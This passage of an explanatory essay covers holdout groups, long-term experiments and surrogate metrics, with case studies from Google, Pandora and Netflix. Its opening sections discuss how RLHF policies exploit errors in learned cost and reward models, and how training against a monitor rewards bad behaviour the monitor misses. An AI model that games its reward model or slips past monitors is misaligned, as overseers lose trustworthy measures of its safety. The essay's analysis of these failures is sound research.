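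Guardrails in A/B tests and constraints in training also differ in how they measure harm. A product team can count app crashes directly and cannot easily make them look like normal use. A constraint on harmful language usually depends on a learned cost model, and the one that Dai and colleagues trained on data from all three rounds misjudged whether an answer was safe for about 14% of test answers. Pandit and colleagues give an example in which a Safe RLHF cost model assigned a harm score of 0.80 to a reply that told someone to call a locksmith, apparently because it mentioned picking locks. Mistakes like that teach a model to avoid harmless subjects. When the cost model mistakes a harmful answer for a safe one, training makes that answer more likely.

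The policy also moves towards outputs that the reward model judges less reliably. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared a reward model's choices with those of a stronger model, treated as ground truth. The two agreed 75.9% of the time on answers resembling the reward model's training data, but only 58.1% of the time on other answers, where chance is 50%. These unfamiliar answers became more common as the policy trained. The paper argues that KL penalties and reward ceilings are too broad, because they hold the policy near its starting point even where the reward model is accurate, and proposes penalising only the unfamiliar outputs. Cost models should have the same weakness, because developers train them in much the same way.

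### Keeping some guardrails out of training

A metric can lose its value as a check once it is used in training. A low score from the cost model after training can mean that the model has become safer, that it has found answers the cost model scores incorrectly, or some of each, and the score alone is not enough to tell which. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, the cost model's estimate of the share of unsafe answers from Alpaca fell from 56% to 4% under RePO, while GPT-4's estimate fell from 76% to 28%. GPT-4 evaluated mostly different prompts and rated a larger share of answers unsafe even before training, so exploitation of the cost model may explain little of the gap. Still, someone who saw only the cost model's estimate would have concluded that the problem was nearly solved.

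The safety test of Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues uses prompts that the model has not trained on, but it scores the answers with the cost model from training. So the test can show that the model's low average cost was not a fluke of the training prompts, but it can't reveal a mistake that the cost model makes on training and test prompts alike. The test's safety guarantee also assumes that users' prompts will resemble those in the test.

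Developers should therefore keep at least one measure of each serious harm out of both the reward and the constraints. The same reasoning applies to monitors (models that check another model's behaviour for signs of trouble), because training against a monitor rewards bad behaviour that the monitor misses as well as real improvement.

Human labels could make the high-confidence test much more independent. Suppose people read the answers to 4,000 unseen prompts and find 60 harmful ones, a rate of 1.5%. The upper bound at 90% confidence is about 1.75%, so the model passes a limit of 2%. A model whose true rate was exactly 2% would pass only about one time in ten, so the developer would have to train against a stricter limit than the final test uses.

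A model cannot learn from a metric that is kept out of training. If the model does poorly on that metric, the developer has to find out why and train again. When a check is hard to fool, such as whether a program compiles, holding it out may not be worth losing the training signal, and the developer can train on it directly. Holding out a metric is most justified when the harm is serious and the training judge is a learned model.

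A held-out measure also becomes less independent of training with repeated use. A developer who compares 20 saved versions of a model on it and keeps the best one has optimised against it, though far less strongly than thousands of updates would. Changing the training data after each failed test also optimises against the measure, but more slowly. Fresh prompts and new human judgements restore some of its independence, and developers can save the most expensive checks for the few models they intend to release.

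## Long-running experiments and holdout groups

Even a metric that a developer keeps out of training usually measures only a model's answers on the day of the test. A two-week A/B test has a similar weakness, because people may respond differently once they are used to a change. To find out whether they do, a firm has to keep comparable groups on different versions for months.

### Separating what users learn from what they see

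If a team runs an A/B test for a year, random assignment keeps the comparison fair, but the final difference combines users' reactions to what they see that day with what they have learned from a year of exposure. Google's search advertising team wanted to measure the learned part separately. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) describes "ads blindness", in which people who have seen poor adverts become less inclined to click on later ones, and "ads sightedness", the opposite.

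Write *Y*(*v*, *h*) for the average number of clicks on adverts by users who see version *v* today after months of version *h*. The result of a long A/B test is then the sum of two effects:

$$Y(B,B) - Y(A,A) = \underbrace{Y(B,A) - Y(A,A)}_{\text{immediate}} + \underbrace{Y(B,B) - Y(B,A)}_{\text{learned}}$$

The immediate effect is often much larger than the learned one, and it shifts with the season and with every update to the advertising system. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang found it basically impossible to correct for those shifts with a statistical model, so they changed the experiment (*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*).

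Their simpler design adds a post-period. After several months, both groups get version A, so any remaining difference between them must come from their different histories. The drawback is that experimenters can't measure this effect until the treatment is over.

To track users' learning as it happened, Google ran a second experiment alongside the first. Each day, it showed version B, for that day only, to a new random set of users from a large pool that almost always saw version A. The long-exposed group's result minus that of these newly exposed users is *Y*(*B*, *B*) − *Y*(*B*, *A*), the learned effect. Google called this a cookie-cookie-day comparison because it identified users by cookies, small files stored in the browser.

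Suppose control users click on 10.0 adverts per 100 searches. Version B shows an extra advert, and newly exposed users click on 11.0 while long-exposed users click on 10.4. An A/B test comparing long-exposed users with control correctly measures a gain of 0.4, which combines an immediate gain of 1.0 with a learned loss of 0.6. If a holiday makes the extra advert more useful and adds 0.5 clicks in both groups that see it, the A/B difference rises to 0.9, but the difference between the two groups on version B is still −0.6.

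### From a learning curve to fewer adverts

Google tracked ten changes to the number of adverts and the way it ranked them. In each case, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level along a curve that was roughly exponential, with the same learning rate *k* for all ten:

$$L(t) = L_\infty\,(1 - e^{-kt})$$

*L*(*t*) is the learned change after *t* days and *L*∞ is the level at which it settles. The learning rate determines how much of the final effect a short test captures. Participants in a workshop described by Sigerson and colleagues said that a ranking change on social media takes about a month to reach half its final effect on daily active users. If that effect follows the same kind of curve, a two-week test captures about 28% of it and a three-month test about 88%. An analyst who knows the rate can multiply the two-week estimate by 3.6 to estimate the final effect, but this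 also multiplies the noise by 3.6.

Google also predicted the final learned effect from metrics available in a short test. The best predictors were the relevance of the adverts people had seen or clicked and the quality of the pages those adverts led to. Each data point was a study lasting about three months, so there were very few data points, and several studies tested similar changes. Hohnhold and colleagues warn that standard checks can seriously overstate a model's accuracy in these conditions, and they preferred simple, interpretable models. They left out changes to the adverts' appearance because the effects were much harder to model.

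Google used the predictions to create an overall evaluation criterion that included long-term effects. In 2011 the company changed the auction that decides which adverts appear, giving more weight to users' satisfaction after they click. It also cut the number of adverts on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say benefited both users and the business. In a short test, showing more adverts might well have looked better, because the extra clicks come before the blindness develops.

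People who keep the same cookie for months may be unusual, but Hohnhold and colleagues argue that this would not explain why advert quality reliably predicts the learned effect, or why stronger treatments have larger effects. However, comparing clicks among people who are still searching leaves out anyone who has stopped using Google, and randomising users cannot show how advertisers will react.

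Analysts can also look for learning in an ordinary A/B test by grouping users by how long they have been in it. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) applies such a method to a Microsoft application with about 300,000 users in each group. Page views fell significantly in the first week, but the effect was no longer significant by the end of the third week. However, the change affected only the first launch after an update, and later launches showed everyone the regular page. The effect may therefore have faded because users stopped encountering the change rather than because they learned.

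A post-period can also be hard to interpret. After Spotify ended an experiment with personalised podcast recommendations, the large differences in listening between the groups quickly shrank, and some disappeared. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) concludes that brief exposure had not changed people's long-term habits. But after the experiment, Spotify briefly removed the shelf of recommended podcasts and then promoted podcast shelves to everyone. Both groups went through the same changes, so the comparison was still fair, but it measured how well habits formed in the experiment lasted while the product was changing.

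### When the effect changes sign

In a few well-known cases, a change that looked harmful at first turned out beneficial, or the reverse. In an account excerpted in *Analytics at Meta* (2023), five Facebook staff describe a test they worked on, in which Facebook sent people only the few notifications it expected them to value most. Usage dropped at first, but the team suspected more satisfied users would eventually come back more often, so it kept the test running for a year. Visits slowly recovered, and by the end of the year the people who received fewer notifications were using Facebook more than the control group.

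Facebook also kept a "minimal integrity holdout", a random group of users whose feeds it ranked with fewer of the rules that demote low-quality posts. Switching off the rules against clickbait and "ad farms", which are sites that exist mainly to show adverts, had the biggest effects. After one month, the group was more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, according to a 2019 internal Facebook document cited by Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024). Their paper, *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, also cites a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz, which reports that the group was less active than other users after two years. The paper gives no figure for that later difference.

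YouTube made the opposite change when it demoted videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks. By three months it had recovered and was higher than in a holdout group that still had the old ranking. These figures come from Cristos Goodrow of YouTube, whom the investor John Doerr quotes in a book on goal-setting.

The notification and YouTube stories are staff members' accounts of decisions that succeeded, and none of the three includes a confidence interval for the later result. The proposed mechanism is still plausible, and Bing tested something close to it by deliberately making search results worse. Users first worked harder to rephrase their queries, then gradually lost confidence and returned less often.

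Some reversals take only weeks. sysdesign-wiki quotes an April 2026 post by Pinterest, a site for saving and sharing images, about a test that removed the part of its system that keeps the home feed varied. People saved more images on the first day, but the effect had turned negative by the second week. A standard two-week test would catch that reversal if the team looked at each day's results and did not stop early.

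### How rare reversals are

Most of the experts at the workshop did not consider reversals a common problem. They thought reversals were overrepresented in the public literature because they make better stories than stable effects. Sigerson and colleagues cite Microsoft's 2012 search of its own experiments, which found no case where a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. Researchers at Google likewise found that short-run effects usually had the same direction as long-run effects, and at Netflix, launch decisions made after two weeks nearly always matched those made after two months.

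Microsoft's result is good evidence that large reversals are rare, but weaker evidence about small ones. Suppose an effect really changes sign, and the test has a 50% chance of detecting the effect at each stage. If the noise at the two stages is independent, both results will be significant only a quarter of the time. The chance is even lower for a metric such as sessions per user, because running the test longer barely makes the estimate more precise.

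Teams usually stop a test early when it is clearly going badly, so they seldom discover that a seemingly harmful change would have become beneficial. Facebook's staff kept their notification test running on a hunch. Sigerson and colleagues point out that platforms therefore have more long-run evidence about changes that began well than about changes that began badly, and that there is little systematic public evidence on either. Effects reverse less often than published cases suggest, but a firm's own archive of long tests probably leaves out some changes that would have gone from bad to good.

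The workshop's participants did agree on where reversals are more likely:

- changes to signals of content quality or relevance, as in the Facebook and YouTube cases;
- aggressive charging in games, which raises revenue until players leave;
- some pricing tests, such as Airbnb's, where how far ahead people book can distort early results.

Reinforcement learning changes the content itself, so the rate of reversals among changes to content quality matters more for reward design than the rate among all A/B tests. A low average rate across thousands of product changes is only weak reassurance about a model trained on users' immediate reactions.

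### Effects that fade or build up

An effect can remain positive over time but change enough to alter a decision. When Pinterest added a badge number to its notifications, an initial A/B test showed a 7% rise in daily active users. John Egan, who worked on growth at the company, wondered whether people would tire of the badges, so his team gave them to 99% of users and withheld them from 1%. CXL's *Hold-Out Groups* reports that the gain had shrunk to 2.5% after a year. The badges were still worth having, but a team that planned around a 7% gain would have overestimated their effect almost threefold.

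Adverts on the internet radio service Pandora had the opposite pattern. From June 2014 to April 2016, the company gave nine groups, each with 1% of listeners, different schedules of adverts in its mobile app, and left another 10% on the usual one. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes the nine schedules, which combined three, four or six breaks an hour with an average of one, one and a half or two adverts per break, giving a range of 3 to 12 adverts an hour. Pandora often had no suitable advert to play, so the group with the most adverts actually heard only a little more than twice as many as the group with the fewest.

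In the 21-month experiment, which covered almost 35 million people, listeners proved three times as sensitive to the number of adverts as a month-long test would have suggested. By the end, according to *Annoying online ads cost business*, a group with more adverts than usual listened for 2.8% fewer hours a week than the control group, and a group with fewer adverts listened for 1.7% more. If the threefold ratio held for the high-advert group, a one-month test would have shown a loss of only about 0.9%. Either test would show that adverts drive listeners away, but a manager might accept a 0.9% loss in return for the extra revenue and refuse a 2.8% loss.

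More adverts also led more people to pay for Pandora's advert-free subscription. In a later experiment with more than seven million users over 18 months, Goli, Reiley and Zhang (2025) found that the effect of adverts on listening took over a year to stabilise, while the effect on subscriptions took less than six months. A six-month test would therefore have been long enough to measure the effect on subscriptions but too short for listening. Google's shared learning rate described only clicking on adverts, so firms should not assume that it applies to other behaviours.

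Some effects take months to develop. Statsig's *Don’t be a Holdout holdout* (2022), a guide from a company that sells experimentation software, describes a Facebook feature that invited viewers of video game streams to join the streamer's community. The main business metrics had not moved after four weeks. The team launched the feature anyway, with a small holdout, and after four months measured a double-digit percentage increase. The guide does not identify the metrics, but an increase that large probably applied only to game streaming, not to Facebook as a whole.

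### Holding back one feature or many

A single-feature holdout, like Pinterest's for badges, withholds one feature from a small group that still receives every other update. It can show whether that feature's effect lasts. A cumulative holdout withholds everything a team releases over some period. According to Statsig, most product teams on Facebook's main app set aside 1% to 5% of users at the start of each half-year. After six months, they compare these users with everyone else, give the held-out users the new features and choose a new group.

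Teams need the cumulative comparison because they cannot simply add up the results of separate tests. Datadog, another vendor of testing software, attributes part of the problem to the winner's curse, the tendency of winning results to be partly luck. Suppose a feature really raises a metric by 0.5%, and the test has a standard error of 0.5 percentage points. The measured gain will be statistically significant only about 17% of the time, and those significant gains will average 1.25%. Ten such winners would appear to add 12.5% but would really add about 5%. The holdout comparison avoids this bias because nobody selected it for being significant.

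Features can also interfere with one another. Spotify's *What is a Holdout Group?* reports cases in which individually positive experiments had a negative effect when combined over several months. A cumulative holdout can reveal the total loss, including small losses that no guardrail detected, but not which features caused it. To find the cause, a team has to withdraw features from new groups of users, and testing every combination of ten features would take 1,024 groups.

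Both designs need a lot of users. On a service with 10 million users, a 1% holdout contains 100,000 people. The visits metric from the first section has a standard deviation 1.2 times its mean, so comparing the holdout with everyone else gives a 95% interval of about ±0.75%. An early effect as small as the 0.4% that Facebook measured would be indistinguishable from noise. The other 99% of users add little precision because most of the uncertainty comes from the smaller group.

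A long holdout is also only as informative as the outcome the firm measures. Since 2013, Facebook has kept a random group of users almost entirely free of adverts from the day they joined. In 2022 this group was about 14.5 million people, or 0.5% of Facebook's 2.9 billion users. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2024) found that users with adverts spent 9.4% less time on Facebook than users without them. Someone who judged the product by time spent would conclude that adverts made it considerably worse.

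They then asked 53,166 people from both groups whether they would give up Facebook for a month for a sum between $5 and $100, and carried out a random 2% of the choices for real money. The median person wanted $31.95 in the group without adverts and $31.04 in the group with them. The 95% interval for the difference ran from $3.06 less with adverts to $1.25 more, so there was no clear evidence that adverts had reduced Facebook's value to its users. Four of the researchers were Meta employees. The survey also covered only active users, so if adverts had driven away the people who valued Facebook least, the median for the group with adverts would be too high.

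### What a holdout costs

A firm that withholds a good feature from a holdout group loses roughly the size of the holdout multiplied by the size of the gain. Pinterest lost about 0.025% of daily active users to its 1% holdout once the badges' effect had settled at 2.5%. A firm with a 5% holdout from a set of features with a combined gain of 12% would lose about 0.6%. Instagram began with a large holdout from adverts because it showed too few adverts to detect their effect with a small group. As the business grew, the holdout became far too expensive, and Statsig says shrinking it took months of risky engineering work.

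Each additional holdout also multiplies the combinations of old and new features that engineers have to test. If the old version breaks and nobody notices, the firm compares its new features with a faulty product. Statsig therefore advises checking holdouts about once a month, even if the full analysis waits until the end. Holding out individual users also works poorly for features that people use together, such as a document editor for teams, because a user without the editor can't work in it with colleagues who have it. The firm can hold back the feature from whole organisations instead, but it then has fewer independent units to compare.

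Over a long test, some people also switch devices or delete their cookies and so see both versions, which usually makes the measured effect smaller than the real one. Tim Stewart, a consultant whom CXL interviewed, argues that many executives ask for holdouts because they distrust their teams' ordinary tests, and that explaining those tests better would cost less. His objection applies mainly to holdouts meant to prove the value of a testing programme, and less to cases where there is a specific reason to expect an effect to change, as with Pandora's adverts.

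Holdouts from safety measures also leave some users exposed to harmful content. Meta says it exempts a small subset of rule-breaking content from immediate enforcement, as a baseline for judging its efforts to reduce such content. A firm can more easily justify delaying a new button than delaying the removal of hate speech, so the most serious harms are the hardest to study this way.

The product also keeps changing during the test. After the effect of Pinterest's badges fell to 2.5%, a change to the platform raised it to 4%. The holdout could show that badges still helped, but it could not by itself separate users' growing indifference from the effects of other updates. Sigerson and colleagues note that in many long experiments, experimenters also update the treatment itself, so the final result reflects a sequence of versions and may not predict the effect of the last one. This would be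 a serious problem for a chatbot developer who replaced the underlying model several times during the holdout.

An algorithm that keeps learning from new data can change even if nobody edits it. If a recommendation system trains on everyone's clicks, the behaviour of users with a new feature can alter what the holdout group sees. The difference between the two groups is then smaller than the difference between giving everyone the feature and giving it to no one. Keeping the data separate creates a different problem, because a system that learns from 1% of users will perform differently from one that learns from all of them.

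## Testing whether a short-term metric predicts a long-term outcome

Because long experiments are expensive, firms run only a few and judge most changes by surrogates, which use short-term results to forecast long-term effects. Those few long experiments are the only way to check whether the forecasts are reliable.

### What a valid surrogate requires

In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice set out a strict criterion for medical trials, where researchers may want to use the size of a tumour in place of survival. Once we know a patient's surrogate outcome, learning which treatment the patient received should tell us nothing more about the long-term outcome. With *W* for the treatment, *S* for the surrogates, *Y* for the long-term outcome and *X* for the person's characteristics beforehand, the criterion is

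$$W \perp Y \mid S, X$$

where ⊥ means "is independent of". It normally holds only if the treatment works entirely through the surrogates and nothing unmeasured affects both the surrogates and the outcome.

A single metric rarely captures every route. Smaller school classes, for example, may raise adult earnings partly through social skills that test scores miss. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, therefore combine several short-term outcomes. The analyst takes historical data that include the long-term outcome, fits a model that predicts it from the surrogates, and applies the model to everyone in the new experiment. The forecast is the average prediction in the treatment group minus the average in the control group. If the model is linear, this is just a weighted sum:

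$$\text{forecast} = \sum_j \gamma_j\, \Delta_j$$

Here Δ is the new experiment's effect on short-term metric *j*, and γ is the weight learned from the historical data. The formula resembles an OEC, except that its weights come from data instead of managers' judgment.

The forecast is correct on average if three assumptions hold. Treatment must be as good as randomly assigned, which an A/B test ensures. The surrogates must meet Prentice's criterion. They must also predict the outcome the same way in the historical data as in the new experiment, an assumption Athey and colleagues call comparability. The two datasets are not enough to test whether all three assumptions hold, because neither contains both the treatment and the long-term outcome.

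Athey and colleagues tested the index on a Californian job training programme from the 1980s. In Riverside, 5,445 welfare recipients took part in a randomised trial, and the programme raised the average employment rate over the next nine years by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers withheld Riverside's later results, fitted an index to data on 13,725 people at three other sites, and tried to estimate the nine-year effect from early data.

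| Quarters of data | Average effect so far | Surrogate index | 95% interval for the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 | 0.5 to 1.7 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 | 3.4 to 5.0 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 4.9 to 7.3 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 | 5.1 to 7.9 |

The programme's effect was large at first and then faded, so anyone who assumed that the first six quarters were typical would have overestimated the long-term effect by more than 80%. The index's estimate, based on the same six quarters, was close to the actual effect.

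With one quarter of data, the index was badly wrong yet had the narrowest interval. The interval was narrow because predictions vary less between people than real outcomes do. If the surrogates explain only 4% of the variation in the outcome, the index's interval is about a fifth as wide as one from measuring the outcome directly. Sigerson and colleagues warn that such intervals leave out any error from failed assumptions, and that a precise forecast that later proves wrong can greatly erode trust.

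Athey and colleagues knew that six quarters were enough only because they had all nine years of results. They suggest building a library of surrogates that have matched long-term effects in several studies, so that researchers can rely on them when evaluating similar new programmes.

### A forecast with the wrong sign

Suppose a change to a news app adds 2 clicks per user, and each click usually leads to 0.1 later visits. The change achieves this with misleading headlines, which reduce users' trust and directly cost 0.5 visits each. The forecast and the truth are then

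$$\text{forecast} = 2 \times 0.1 = +0.2, \qquad \text{truth} = 2 \times 0.1 - 0.5 = -0.3$$

Statisticians call this a surrogate paradox, in which the outcome gets worse even though the surrogate improves and normally goes along with a better outcome. The firm's forecast fails because the change also affects visits in a way that clicks do not measure. The firm has counted the clicks correctly and may still be right about what a click is normally worth.

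Adding a second surrogate helps to the extent that it captures the part of the effect the first one misses. If the time people spend on each article captures 60% of the lost trust, the forecast becomes 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, which is too high but has the right sign. If it captures only 30%, the forecast is 0.2 − 0.15 = +0.05, which still has the wrong sign. Athey and colleagues give a similar example of a clickbait advert, where using both clicks and time on the advertiser's website is likely to reduce the bias but may not remove it.

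### Learning from users or from experiments

A firm can estimate what a click is worth by comparing users with one another, or by comparing past experiments.

Comparing users is easier, since every firm has plenty of data on them, but the comparison is confounded because people with more interest or free time do more of everything. Suppose casual users average 10 clicks and 5 later visits, while keen users average 20 clicks and 10 later visits. Each extra click then appears to add 0.5 visits. If a click really causes only 0.1 visits, an index fitted to these users would predict one extra visit from a change that adds 2 clicks, five times the true gain.

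Controlling for users' characteristics may not solve this. Sigerson and colleagues point to Pandora's 21-month advert experiment, in which observational methods often gave biased estimates of the long-term effect, sometimes with the wrong sign, even with rich controls. A firm's own past decisions can also distort the data. *Estimating the longterm effects of novel treatments* gives the example of a firm that invests in the same customers repeatedly. Because the later investments raise long-term revenue, the index overstates how much of that revenue comes from the customers' early response, and its forecasts for a new investment are too high.

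The bias can also go the other way. *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) compared surrogate forecasts with the actual results of nine long randomised trials in development economics and found that the forecasts tended to be too low. An analyst therefore can't correct the bias by lowering every forecast.

Permanent changes are also difficult to evaluate because standard surrogate methods assume a treatment that ends, such as a training course, whereas a new ranking algorithm keeps affecting people after the test. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) models how the treatment and users' behaviour in one period together lead to their behaviour in the next, then repeats that step into the future. In two experiments on the Chinese social network WeChat, each with more than a million users,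 this method reduced bias by an average of 59.8% compared with simpler extrapolations. It depends on users continuing to respond in much the same way from one period to the next.

Experts at a workshop described by Sigerson and colleagues broadly agreed that firms should learn surrogates from experiments where possible. But two organisations that learned surrogates from user data instead reported that, in A/B tests, effects on those surrogates were highly correlated with long-term effects. A biased forecast can still lead to the right launch decision if it has the right sign.

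### Noise that looks like a relationship

An analyst can plot each past experiment as a point, with its effect on clicks on one axis and its effect on later visits on the other, and fit a line. Random assignment balances keen and casual users on average, so the slope should estimate how many later visits each extra click causes, provided that the tested changes' other effects on visits are unrelated to their effects on clicks.

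However, random assignment rarely balances the groups exactly. If the treatment group happens to contain slightly more keen users, its clicks and its later visits will both be too high. In another test, both will be too low. These errors line up along the slope found among users, so the confounding returns through chance imbalances. For one proxy and tests of equal size, the fitted slope tends towards

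$$\lambda\,\beta + (1-\lambda)\,b$$

where β is the true effect of a click, *b* is the slope among users, and λ is the share of the variation in measured click effects that is real rather than noise.

In the example above, β is 0.1 and *b* is 0.5. If half the variation is noise, the slope comes out at 0.3, three times the true value. Adding more tests of the same size makes the estimate more precise but leaves it centered on 0.3. Tests with four times as many users would have a quarter of the noise variance, which would raise λ to 0.8 and bring the slope down to 0.18.

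The fitted slope can even have the wrong sign. Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, point out that people who click more may also buy more, while making a page more like clickbait raises clicks and lowers purchases. If the true slope were −0.1 in the example, the fitted slope would be +0.2.

Analysts can see the problem by creating placebo experiments, in which they randomly reshuffle who was in the treatment group in real data. No true effects remain, so λ is zero, but the plot still shows a strong relationship, with the same slope as among individual users. Bibaut and colleagues saw the bias in 96 comparisons from Netflix. When they reduced each experiment to one million users, the slope was about 50% steeper than with 15 million.

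### Two ways to remove the noise

In experiment splitting, an analyst randomly divides the users of each test into halves A and B and computes the treatment effects separately in each. Both halves received the same change, so they share the same true effects, but a surplus of keen users in one half says nothing about the other. The analyst can then compare the effect on clicks in one half with the effect on visits in the other:

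$$\text{slope} = \frac{\text{Cov}(\text{clicks}_A,\ \text{visits}_B)}{\text{Cov}(\text{clicks}_A,\ \text{clicks}_B)}$$

An ordinary regression of visits in B on clicks in A would give too small a slope, because it would divide by the variance of clicks in A, which still includes noise. Splitting also requires data on individual users from every past test, which is a lot to process for a firm that has run thousands of tests.

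Bibaut and colleagues propose subtracting the noise instead. The observed covariance between effects on clicks and visits is the true covariance plus the covariance of the errors. A firm can estimate the error part precisely from its whole user base, scale it to the size of each test and subtract it. It can correct the variance of the effects on clicks in the same way. This method needs only summary results from each experiment, but it assumes that the relationship between metrics among users is about the same in every test. At Netflix, the correction reduced the median bias by about 63% in the cut-down experiments. Bias was measured against the same correction applied to the full experiments, so this result shows that the method needs less data but doesn't show that its estimates are correct.

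Meta takes a related approach, described in a 2026 case study that Sigerson and colleagues cite. It uses experiments as instruments to build a model that predicts long-term changes for new experiments. An instrument is something that shifts the proxy but has no other connection to the outcome, and random assignment is a natural candidate. In the textbook version, an analyst predicts each person's clicks from their experiment and group, then relates their later visits to those predictions. Bibaut and colleagues show that with one instrument per experiment this gives the same slope as the naive regression, so instruments alone do not remove the noise when effects are small. Meta also regularises the model, which pulls the weights towards zero unless the data strongly support them.

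Removing shared noise can make it harder to choose between metrics. *The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026) gives an example with two candidates. True effects on metric A have a covariance of 1.0 with true effects on the long-term outcome, and those on metric B have a covariance of 0.8, so A is better. Shared noise adds 1.0 to A's covariance and 0.4 to B's, giving observed values of 2.0 and 1.2. Subtracting the noise recovers the true values but shrinks the gap from 0.8 to 0.2. The uncertainty from having a limited number of experiments stays the same, so the analyst needs 16 times as many experiments to rank the metrics as reliably as before.

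Provenzano, who works at the online fashion retailer Zalando, studied 262 experiments and 69 candidate metrics. Metrics that shared more noise with the long-term outcome also tended to agree with it better after Provenzano removed the noise by splitting. In simulations based on those experiments, the uncorrected method put two metrics in the right order 81.7% of the time. Two methods that removed the shared noise completely were right 73.0% and 64.3% of the time, while a milder one, which adjusted only for noise in the proxy, was right 85.4% of the time. The methods ranked similarly on real experiments that Provenzano had set aside, although no single difference was statistically significant.

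This result depends on the outcome being unusually noisy, with only about 10% of the variation in measured effects being real. It would also reverse if the metrics most correlated with the outcome among users were the ones that changes tend to improve while making the outcome worse, as with clickbait. A firm that wants to know what a click is worth should therefore remove the noise, but a firm choosing among metrics should first use splitting to check whether the noise helps it pick good ones.

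### Do surrogates lead to the same decisions?

In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) compared forecasts with longer-term results for 1,098 changed versions in 200 Netflix tests of personalisation algorithms. They forecast a metric's average over 63 days from its daily values over the first 14. Their surrogate index used only that metric, which makes it an autosurrogate, a short-term version of the outcome itself.

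The forecasts and the 63-day results led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. A forecast that never found an effect would have agreed about 79% of the time, because that share of the 63-day results was not significant, so the 95% is less impressive than it sounds. It also conflicts with the reported share of forecasts that were not significant, about 86.5%. That is 7.5 percentage points higher than the share for the 63-day results, so the two must have disagreed at least 7.5% of the time.

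The results for launches are more informative. Of the versions that would have launched based on the forecast, 79% had a significant gain at 63 days, and none turned out to be significantly harmful. These launches would have included 65% of all the versions with a significant gain at 63 days. Some of the apparent mistakes may have been real improvements, since the 63-day results were noisy too.

Zhang and colleagues argue that missing 35% of the winners is acceptable if tests become much shorter. Netflix would need about 53% more tests to find the same gains, and two-week tests would let it run up to four times as many. The argument assumes that the extra ideas are as good as the existing ones. The 63-day average includes the 14 days used to forecast it, so it is easier to predict than, for example, whether people still subscribe a year later.

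Even so, the workshop's participants broadly agreed that it is often hard to beat a simple autosurrogate. Netflix's high agreement rate leaves a more elaborate index little room to improve on the decisions, though it might still give better estimates of how large the effects are. Participants did name situations in which autosurrogates do badly:

- The outcome has no short-term version, as with the share of users active in a month when the test lasts a week.
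- The outcome is rare, as with travel bookings, so the firm needs earlier signs of intent.
- Revenue and engagement pull against each other in the short term.
- The product is new or has changed radically.

Participants also preferred simple surrogates because decision-makers often ask why a forecast moved. If an index combines dozens of metrics in a flexible model, an analyst may not be able to explain the movement. The team then cannot tell whether a rise reflects a real improvement or a change that the index handles badly. Statisticians are still developing more complex indices. Lal, Imbens and Hull (2026), in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies*, propose using regularised regression to combine large numbers of proxies.

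A firm can also check which launch rule would have produced the best results in the past, without working out what causes what. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix used 123 past tests to compare an existing proxy with a new one by the total long-term gain from the launches each would have led to. The new proxy did better, and Netflix adopted it. Such a comparison has to use one set of users to make each decision and another to measure the resulting gain. When Provenzano used the same customers for both, the apparent gain from the uncorrected method more than doubled.

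### The best weights depend on the size of the test

A metric can follow the long-term outcome closely and still be useless in a small test, because noise hides its movements. Google researchers put both considerations into one measure in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*. They define a proxy's quality as the correlation between its measured effect in a new test and the true long-term effect:

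$$\text{quality} = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1 + \text{noise}/\text{signal}}}$$

Here ρ is the correlation between the true effects on the proxy and on the outcome. Noise is the variance of the measurement error in the new test, and signal is how much the true effects on the proxy vary from test to test.

Suppose that in a small test, metric A has a correlation of 0.9 and a noise-to-signal ratio of 8, while metric B has a correlation of 0.5 and a ratio of 0.5. A's quality is 0.30 and B's is 0.41, so the team should use B. With 16 times as many users, the ratios fall to 0.5 and 0.03. A's quality rises to 0.73 and B's only to 0.49, so the team should switch to A.

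The researchers applied this to 307 tests of a recommendation system and combined three metrics with weights that depended on the number of users in each test. They first used a statistical model to separate true effects from noise, for the same reason as at Netflix. On held-out tests, the combination had a quality of 0.302, compared with 0.258 for the best single metric and 0.279 for an older combination with fixed weights. The new method maximises quality by design, so a fairer comparison is how often the proxy and the long-term outcome were both significant in the same direction, minus how often they were significant in opposite directions. On this score, which has a maximum of 1, the new combination reached 0.666, while the older one and the best single metric both reached 0.611. The improvement is modest, and one of the single metrics detected significant effects twice as often.

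Sometimes a test can measure the target metric, but too imprecisely to rely on. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, studies this situation at Netflix, calling the target "plays" and the proxy "clicks". In 15 tests with 50 changed versions, about 60% of the versions had a significant effect on clicks and only about 25% on plays. Chou bases the decision on a weighted average of the two effects, choosing the weights that should bring the largest total gain in plays. Below about 2 million users per group, all the weight goes to clicks. At 5 million, the typical size, clicks get 52% of the weight, and at 25 million, plays get about 90%.

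Chou's simulations also show that when a team relies only on an imperfect proxy, false positives become more common as tests get larger, although people usually expect larger tests to be safer. Suppose a change raises clicks but not plays. A small test will often miss the rise in clicks, so the team leaves the product as it is, but a large test will detect the rise, and the team will launch a change with no benefit. Even so, clicks alone brought higher expected gains than plays alone at every test size in Netflix's data, and the blend did better than either.

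### Outside the experiments that produced the surrogate

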